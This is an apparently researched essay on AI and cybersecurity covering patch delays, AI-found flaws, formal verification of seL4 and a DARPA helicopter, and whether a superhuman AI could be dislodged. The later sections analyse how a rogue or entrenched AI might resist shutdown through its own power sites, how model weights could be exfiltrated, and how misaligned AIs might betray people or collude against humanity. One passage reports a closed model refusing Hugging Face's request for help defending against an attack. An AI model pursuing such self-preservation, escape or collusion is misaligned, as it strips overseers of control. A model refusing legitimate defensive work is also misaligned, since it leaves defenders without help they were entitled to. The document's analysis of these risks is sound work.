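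A published fix protects only the organizations that install it. Suppose the maker of Tarn's factory software fixes a flaw in two weeks. Tarn has to test the fix first, because a faulty one could stop production, and it restarts its factory systems only once a month. The flaw may therefore remain unfixed at Tarn for six weeks after its discovery. During the last four of those weeks, attackers can use the published fix to build an attack.

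Tarn uses software from dozens of makers, many of which are now finding flaws faster. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British agency, warned organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" of updates that they would have to install quickly, The Record reports. AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to find flaws, but not yet the effort needed to test a repair on a running factory.

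### Whether flaws can run out

The value of these repairs depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose an attacker knows one flaw in a browser, and the maker finds and fixes 271 flaws more or less at random. If the browser had 300 flaws to begin with, there is a 90% chance that the attacker's flaw is among those fixed. If it had 30,000, the chance is below 1%.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that flaws are finite and that defenders will be able to find them all. Attackers used to have an advantage with flaws that people could find but machines could not, because an attacker could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, while a defender could not examine the whole program that closely. If AI can cheaply find every flaw a person can, attackers lose this advantage.

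Holley also doesn't expect future models to keep discovering ever stranger flaws. Mozilla had seen Mythos Preview find no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Firefox is designed in separate parts so that people can understand it. But Mozilla's evidence comes from one model, early in its use. Holley concedes that as AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws might then multiply as fast as AI can find them.

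Older evidence suggested that defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers hold. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits. They lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public or stopped being useful. Within a year, outsiders had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile. If defenders find so few of them, there must be many flaws, or the two sides must search in very different ways.

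The second explanation matters more now. The specialists who built that stockpile looked for flaws that others would miss, and people can search only a little code. Today many attackers and defenders use the same few AI models, so they may well find the same flaws.

Glasswing provides limited evidence of how often different people find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is equal to about 9% of the 202 fixed flaws on the list, in under five months, which would be much more overlap than RAND found in a year. However, several people are more likely to have noticed a fixed flaw than an unfixed one, so the overlap among all 26,153 findings could be far lower.

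Mozilla wrote in May that Firefox still had flaws left to find. In October, Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws that OpenAI's tools had helped to find, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). The 81 flaws that OpenAI announced in November may include some of the same ones. The counts of 271, 167 and 81 do not establish a decline, because they come from different models and different amounts of searching, and programmers kept adding code in between.

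Results for the file-transfer program curl suggest the opposite. Garrity, citing curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that Mythos Preview reported five flaws in the program and only one turned out to be a real vulnerability. Curl is far smaller than Firefox, and people have examined it closely for years, so perhaps both sides of the dispute are right about different programs. A defender who runs only a little well-examined software could come close to fixing every flaw, while one who needs a whole browser has many more to fix.

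The dispute also rests on the assumption that defenders fix flaws one at a time. When Mozilla froze the objects that attackers had been altering, it stopped many possible attacks at once, including any that nobody had found yet. The number of remaining flaws matters less if changes like this make whole groups of them useless to attackers. Programmers can also prevent some very common kinds of flaw by writing in languages such as Rust, though Mozilla can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

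### AI attackers against AI defenders

In 23 contests run for *Cybersecurity AI*, two teams of AI agents each defended their own vulnerable machine while trying to get into the other team's. The defenders patched a flaw in 54.3% of cases, and the attackers got in 28.3% of the time.

Some patches broke the service they were meant to protect, which weakens the apparent advantage for defence. Tarn, for example, could stop any attack on its ordering site by switching it off, but then its customers couldn't order. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion as well.

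Neither of the lower figures differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but this doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. With two teams in each of 23 contests, each percentage rests on only 46 results. Even the 13-point gap between 28.3% and 15.2% could be chance, or it could be a real advantage for attackers that the experiment was too small to confirm. Such games also differ from real intrusions because the organizers plant flaws on purpose and there are no employees to deceive. The 2025 models are also now well behind current ones.

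More recent tests mostly measure attack alone. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. This shows that a model can link the stages of an intrusion, but the simulations didn't include sixty specialists with their own AI trying to remove the intruder.

AI has been used for both attack and defence in at least one real incident. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous agent was attacking it. The company first asked for help from a closed model, which users can reach only through its maker's service. The model refused because its safeguards treated the request as dangerous. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to help fend off the attack (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave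 of cyber attacks*).

Rules meant to restrain attackers can therefore slow defenders too. The attacker's model is unknown, so the case can't show whether a weaker model can beat a stronger one. In October, attackers ran agents against the coding platform OpenCode for 48 hours. They got into 1.4% of its users' accounts and spent some users' money.

Britain's cyber agency wants contests between AI attackers and AI defenders to become routine. Futurescot reports that under the agency's plan, "red" agents would search for weaknesses in an organization's systems while "blue" agents detected and contained attacks in real time. This would let defenders practise against an AI attacker before they faced a real one. But a blue agent needs permission to close accounts and disconnect machines, and an intruder who took it over would have those permissions too.

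### What a weaker model can do

A small group usually can't use the strongest models freely, but it can download weaker ones and remove their safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that these downloadable models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. That delay is more useful to a company that repairs flaws in a day than to one that updates its factory once a month.

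The gap before downloadable models catch up gives defenders a head start. If it also held for Mythos Preview, which defenders were using by April, downloadable models would have reached its level in October or November. A defender who had by then fixed every flaw Mythos could find would have left little for an attacker with an equally capable model. A repair takes two weeks on average, so six months is plenty of time to fix any single flaw. But maintainers in the open-source part of Glasswing had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws after nearly five months, which was most of their head start.

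A stronger model can find many more flaws than a weaker one. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox after Opus 4.6 had found 22, although Mozilla had also improved its search system in the meantime, so the increase was not all due to the model. If a weaker model finds only flaws that the stronger one has already found, a defender who fixes them all is safe from attackers using the weaker model, at least where software flaws are concerned. Those attackers can still succeed if the weaker model sometimes finds flaws that the stronger one missed.

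The overlap between the flaws that strong and weak models find is therefore the most important number here, and one of the least studied. The later discoveries in Firefox show that one very capable model missed flaws or that new ones had appeared, but another very capable model made those discoveries, so they don't show what a weak model could find. A better test would be to give a small downloadable model the code after the stronger model's repairs and count the flaws it could still exploit. The small model would need many attempts, since a weak attacker's main advantage is that each one costs so little.

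Weaker models are already good at turning known flaws into attacks, which doesn't require discovering new ones. GLM 5.3 did this using Firefox's published fixes. Stronger models do it in bulk. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and built 948 working attacks that give an intruder wider permissions. If downloadable models can do the same in half a year, anyone still running an unpatched version will face these attacks from people who couldn't have written them on their own.

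A defender's stronger model helps only where the defender uses it. The agents that found a big company's forgotten control panel did not have to beat its best security tools, because those tools were apparently protecting something else. A challenger with a weaker model would look for the same kind of gap in an AI's defences, and could keep looking for a long time. But the AI could also search all its own systems, and would have had the better model before the challenger did.

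## Which weaknesses would remain in a system defended by a superhuman AI

An AI that searched all its own systems would find the old support sites and forgotten passwords that let in many human intruders. But those intruders also deceived staff, came in through suppliers and exploited software flaws, and they benefited from tight budgets and slow responses. Many could try repeatedly from places the police couldn't reach, and buy whatever they lacked. Some of these weaknesses come from the limits of human defenders and would disappear if a superhuman AI took over the defense. Others would remain because a useful system has to take instructions from someone, get its parts from somewhere and let information in.

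### Staff and suppliers

The help desk is probably the easiest weakness for an AI to fix. An AI could answer every call to Tarn Instruments, the invented pump maker, compare each caller's story with the employee's calendar and earlier calls, and apply the rules equally strictly at any time. It would still have trouble verifying the identity of the salesman who left his laptop, phone and key on a train. If an impostor knows the same facts as he does, even a very intelligent AI can't tell which caller is genuine unless Tarn arranged some better proof beforehand.

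An AI that serves a company or a government takes orders from certain people, and anyone who can convincingly impersonate them gains their authority. If Tarn replaced its 9,000 employees with AI, there might be only five people left worth deceiving, and Tarn could protect five people very well. The number can't fall to zero unless the AI takes orders from nobody, so an AI that had escaped its owners' control would be harder to attack this way than one that still obeyed them.

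An AI could also do the work of contractors like Sitel, and check a supplier's software line by line or write its own. It would have caught the tampered copy of Homebrew that a Binance engineer installed. But an AI can't easily inspect the inside of a finished chip, and it depends on whoever makes its chips.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and may kill everyone by 2030. Buterin expects cybersecurity to favour defenders in the end, but thinks hardware will need much higher standards too. Manufacturers would have to make critical chips in a way that lets others verify the result.

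### What a proof about software guarantees

Mozilla removes flaws from Firefox largely by finding them one at a time. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has no flaws of a given kind.

Suppose one of Tarn's pumps must never deliver more than 10 millilitres a minute. Tarn could test ten thousand combinations of settings without finding a violation, but an attacker will look for one that Tarn did not try. A proof covers every combination. If the flow rate starts at zero, and every line of code that can change it first checks that the new value is at most 10, the program can never set a higher rate, whatever anyone types. Proofs about real programs have thousands of steps, so they are written in a formal language that lets a small program check that each step follows from the ones before. But the proof can't show that 10 was the right limit for the patient.

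The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps other programs apart. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and a proof of roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof shows that the code always behaves as its specification requires. According to the seL4 project, this alone rules out classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

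*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes three further guarantees, which hold if the system's designers have set the permissions suitably:

- no program can ever gain more authority than the permissions allow
- no program can change data that it has no permission to change
- no program can learn another's secrets without permission, at least through the channels that the proof covers

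These guarantees depend on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The table shows some of them.

| Assumption | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct | A mistake in how the kernel starts or stops running |
| About 1,200 lines of code load the kernel properly | An error before the kernel is in charge |
| The hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it | A faulty or altered chip |
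| Devices that can write directly to memory behave properly | A device that overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel that could leak information | Secrets that leak through the timing of operations |

Researchers have verified code of the first two kinds in other projects or earlier versions, so some of these gaps could close. The developers know that the last assumption is false, so they limit their claim about secrets. They also accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, but a short list of assumptions is much easier to check than thousands of lines of code.

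### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested this approach on real vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In 2013 it had a *red team* of professional hackers try to break into Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. The team gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere.

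Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the computer that communicates with the ground. They put the old software in a compartment on top of seL4, split it into several compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most important parts. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that the red team spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team full control of the camera compartment. Even with that control and all the code and documentation, the team could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the rest of the helicopter. In February 2017, the helicopter withstood similar attacks in flight with people on board.

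This is good evidence that a small verified core can stop lateral movement, since the attackers began with a foothold and more information than most intruders get. But six weeks is short compared with the nearly five months the Binance attackers took, and a helicopter computer does far less than an exchange. DARPA also says that nobody has hacked the system since, and that hackers at the DEF CON conference failed against a drone protected the same way. However, DARPA paid for the programme and does not say how many serious attempts there were.

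DARPA also writes that a proof of correct behaviour "implies someone cannot hack it", which is more than seL4's developers claim. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that still threatens drones built this way.

The method works best when keeping components apart is enough to guarantee safety, and is much less useful when safety depends on the behaviour of many large components. Engineers can prove that a camera program will never write to the flight computer's memory, but nobody knows how to define "always judge requests wisely" precisely enough to prove that a program does it.

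### How far AI has cut the cost of proofs

People used to write these proofs by hand, and a single step could take an expert days. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026), existing AI models failed on a typical theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

Four months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported much better results with Claude Opus 4.7. The model worked on one *lemma*, a smaller theorem within a larger proof, at a time. It could try up to thirty times, and a checker returned the exact error after each failed attempt. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for proving things about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. It also proved 217 lemmas about the standard libraries of the programming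 language Rust. Earlier systems, tested on mostly easier theorems, had proved between 12% and 48% of them.

Experts had already done some of the hardest work, though, by choosing the 4,257 lemmas and arranging them so that each could build on others. The model may also have seen some of the original proofs in training.

*SeVerus* (2026) tested agents on more of this work by withholding more and more of the supporting proof. On three small Rust projects, the two best agents rebuilt everything that was withheld. On larger projects, they proved about 160 of 180 lemmas in one but fewer than a third of the 153 in an operating-system kernel. On the largest, with 655 lemmas, they succeeded only when they were given almost the whole proof. The test used only a sample of the possible tasks, so the agents might have managed somewhat more.

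*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) reports that the verification of seL4 involves about 70,000 separate goals. It also cites a 94% success rate for the leading agent on another set of software proofs. At that rate, an agent would leave about 4,200 of the seL4 goals unproved, and an attacker might need only one of those gaps.

By late 2026, AI had made proofs much easier to produce, but it could not yet verify any large program from start to finish. At seL4's ratio of about 23 lines of proof per line of code, a program of ten million lines would need about 230 million lines of proof. A superhuman AI might write them, but keeping the critical part of the software small would be better. DARPA estimates that about 80% of known software vulnerabilities involve parsing, the step that turns outside input into data a program can use, so verifying only that step could prevent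 a large share of attacks.

### Correct software and wrong instructions

Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* lists the properties that researchers proved about the HACMS vehicles, including that a vehicle would act on every authenticated message it received. This is desirable in a helicopter, which needs to obey its operators. But Binance's signing service also acted on authenticated requests, including those the thieves sent.

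The attackers had obtained the means to install a program that this service accepted, so a proof that the service signed every request from an authorized program, and no others, would not have stopped the theft. At Bybit, a proof that the signing page worked correctly would not have helped either, because the attackers replaced the page.

Proofs of other properties could have helped. Bybit's employees could have used signing devices proven to display, in plain words, where the money was going and who would control the wallet afterwards. They would have seen that the transfer wasn't routine, provided they read the display. Binance could have turned the payment limit and the delay discussed earlier into two rules for its signing service:

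- sign away no more than $50 million in any ten minutes
- wait a day before any change in who controls a wallet

If a proof had shown that no request could bypass these rules, the attackers could have taken at most $100 million between 20:05 and 20:24 and could not have captured the biggest Ethereum wallet that evening.

The withdrawal rules would also delay honest customers whenever many of them withdrew at once. A patient thief might keep withdrawals just below the limit for weeks. Attackers would also target whoever could change the rules, so the ability to change them would need at least as much protection as the money.

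Buterin expects two kinds of bug to survive even when AI checks all code before release. Some will arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to put into a program. Others will remain in parts that don't matter for security, where companies will prefer new features to fewer bugs. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over a system that keeps people alive.

The Binance theft suggests that this is too optimistic about the first kind. The signing service was as critical as any system in the company, and it carried out instructions that nobody at Binance intended. However, a limit on payments is a simple rule. A superhuman AI could propose thousands of such rules and test them against simulated thefts, and it would probably have proposed this one.

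### Money, speed and the number of attempts

An AI with more to lose than any company has reason to spend more on defence than companies do, and cheap AI labour would let it buy more defence for the same money. But the people who run it may face pressures other than profit. Kokotajlo doubts that the United States would build its AI-run forces to withstand disloyal AI, partly because the precautions would slow the country down in a race with China. An AI with no rivals would not face this pressure to move fast.

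Slow response is less likely to remain a weakness, at least against digital attacks. The few minutes that Binance's staff had to cancel the attackers' instruction would be plenty of time for an AI, though replacing damaged machines would still take days or weeks. An automatic response can also be a weakness. If Tarn's AI stops the factory at any sign of an intruder, an attacker who wants to stop production only has to fake one.

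Challengers would have no safe haven if the AI controlled the whole world, and *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought) assumes something close to this. Without that control, a rival state could protect challengers as North Korea protects its hackers.

A challenger with a copy of the defender's software would not even need a safe haven, because it could practise in private, where failures would have little consequence and alert nobody. Much weaker programs have beaten superhuman Go programs after training against them to find their blind spots. The danger is greatest for parts of the system that nobody has verified, since having all the code did not help the HACMS red team against verified software.

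If stolen logins stopped working, the market for access would shrink, but a rare flaw or a willing insider might become far more valuable. To get into an AI that controlled a large part of the economy, a challenger could offer insiders far more than Lapsus$ did.

The insider could be an AI. In the comments on Buterin's essay, a reader called GideonF suggested that a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't intend) might help humanity defeat its rivals in return for most of the future's resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't verify or enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden thought several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

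### Weaknesses an AI would add

AI models learn most of their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This lets them handle requests that no programmer foresaw, but carefully crafted input can also make them behave in ways their makers did not expect. A verified kernel would not prevent this, since it would run the manipulated model just as it runs any other program.

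The defender could run the model in its own compartment, as Boeing did with the camera, and have a small verified program check every action the model proposed. At Tarn, the model could decide which supplier to pay, but the program would refuse any payment over $1 million without a second approval. This limits both the damage a misled model can do and how much the model can do on its own, and a defender in a hurry may remove the check.

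**Identical copies.** Several AI defenders add little protection if they are copies of one model, because an attack that fools one will probably fool the others. Using models from different companies might help less than it seems. Abram Demski, another commenter on the essay, pointed out that even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data.

A superhuman defender would know this and could train some of its guard models differently. It could also use simple fixed limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. But it would lose some efficiency, since running many copies of the best model usually gets the most work done for the money.

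An AI also needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, however good its software is. If it ran in a single known building, the building's owner could stop it by cutting the power, without any hacking. An AI with many sites, its own generators and robots to guard them would be much harder to stop. Building all of that would take time, and until it was done the AI would depend on people who could still refuse to help.

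### What RAND found about stopping a rogue AI

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States could act quickly, and on its own, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It finds serious problems with all three.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. It would take about 150 explosions to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would shield many computers, other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike, and people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI.

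Shutting down the internet would also harm people, and a clever AI could probably find other routes for its messages. Even if the shutdown worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to remove the AI without using the internet.

The third option is to use specialized AI. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI runs on and use up their computing power. A *hunter/killer AI* would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more promising than the other options, but they don't exist yet. Making them independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might make them impossible to control.

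The hunter/killer AI's main advantage would be computing power, because it could use whole data centres while a rogue AI might have to steal capacity from many scattered machines. But an entrenched AI would probably already control the data centres, leaving the challenger to search for spare machines. RAND's most promising option is therefore weakest against an entrenched AI, the case most relevant here.

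The study does not cover local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though it describes them as likely to be critical to an overall strategy. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore apply to an AI that has already spread, not to one still running in a few known places.

### Would a complex system always stay breakable?

In *AI 2027*, 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI think at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin argues that if these copies can't write code without serious flaws, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. If he is right, that would remove much of the uncertainty about cybersecurity in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's forecast of a very stable AI-run order.

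Buterin wants better defences so that people can protect themselves against a hostile AI. But if a hostile AI gained power first, the same defences would protect it from people. Buterin's evidence for the trend is also thin. It includes a chart of falling bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

Kokotajlo thinks offence generally beats defence when AI is involved. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* also says the balance has long favoured attackers and that AI could tip it completely. *The dual-use gap* asks who guarantees that the defending AI will find every path before the attacking AI does.

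The strongest argument that systems will always be breakable rests on limits that any useful system would have, rather than on current trends. A useful system must accept information from outside and act on some of it. Somebody, possibly the AI itself, must be able to change the system so that it can be adapted and repaired. Its designers have to describe in advance everything it must not do, and an attacker needs only one harmful action that they left out. Every proof of its security also relies on assumptions about the physical world that no proof covers. More intelligence can make each of these gaps smaller, but it's hard to see how it could close them all.

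This argument is convincing about whether an intruder could get in. It doesn't show that a particular challenger would find a gap in time, or that the gap would lead to anything valuable. For example, the red team had complete control of the helicopter's camera but couldn't affect the flight. The argument also doesn't show that an intruder could keep control while copies of the AI elsewhere noticed the attack and repaired the damage.

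### Three scenarios

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who guards the AI and how far behind the challenger is. The table covers three cases: an AI guarded like today's best companies, an AI that has rebuilt its own software, and an AI facing a challenger AI only months behind it. The table's entries are judgements, since nobody has observed the second or third case.

| Scenario | Entry | Objective | Lasting control |
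|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded like today's best companies | Likely after enough varied attempts | Possible, especially theft or a short misuse | Very unlikely while the owners can cut the power and restore backups |
| Has rebuilt its own software | Possible in the outer parts | Hard without a gap in the rules, an altered chip or a misled model | Very unlikely through software alone |
| Faces a challenger AI months behind | Depends on how the defender used its lead | Possible if important software is still unverified | Unlikely, unless the challenger also has great resources outside the system |

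**An AI guarded like today's best companies** is not superhumanly defended, so the human cases apply to it almost directly. An intruder could deceive an employee, come in through a contractor or exploit an unfixed flaw. Copying the model would be a realistic goal, but simple limits could make it slow. If the model's files took up two terabytes and the only connection out of the building carried 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than 18 days, giving the owners time to notice.

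An intruder could avoid this limit by using the model on the owners' machines, for example to approve false payments for an afternoon. The owners could then switch the machines off and restart from a clean copy. If they left the timing to the AI, it might be misled into acting too late.

An AI that has rebuilt its own software would resemble the helicopter on a much larger scale. Its critical parts would be small, verified and isolated, so a break-in elsewhere would not spread to them. A human group would gain little from searching those parts for ordinary software flaws. Its best chances would be to pose as someone the AI obeys, tamper with chips before delivery or feed the AI false information. Any of these could achieve a limited objective, but to unseat the AI, the group would probably also need to control its power supply or persuade its owners to replace it.

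Rebuilding would be dangerous. If the AI had already accepted a false instruction or an altered chip, it might carry the mistake into everything it built afterward and then prove its software correct on the basis of that mistake.

Companies only months behind the leader can be close to it in ability. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable to Mythos. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models, although reproducing a result is usually easier than getting it first.

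A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI thinks as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. At 2,400 times human speed, each copy would do 600 years of thinking in three months and 1,200 in six. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose, and would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson, another commenter, replied that a six-month gap seems fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years.

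They may be thinking of different parts of the contest. A lead of 600 years' thinking could decide who finds a software flaw first, but a power station still takes time to build. A challenger with its own factories, data centres and government support could therefore survive losing in cyberspace and try something else.

Proofs would also change how much the lead matters. A challenger attacking unverified software benefits from every improvement in its skill, but even an AI cleverer than the defender couldn't defeat a correct proof and would have to attack its assumptions instead. The challenger's best opportunity would therefore come before the leader finished rebuilding its software. In the slower of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the leading American companies merge, and Kokotajlo expects power to have become too concentrated by then for a rival to catch up. In that case, there might be no challenger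 three months behind when the opportunity came.
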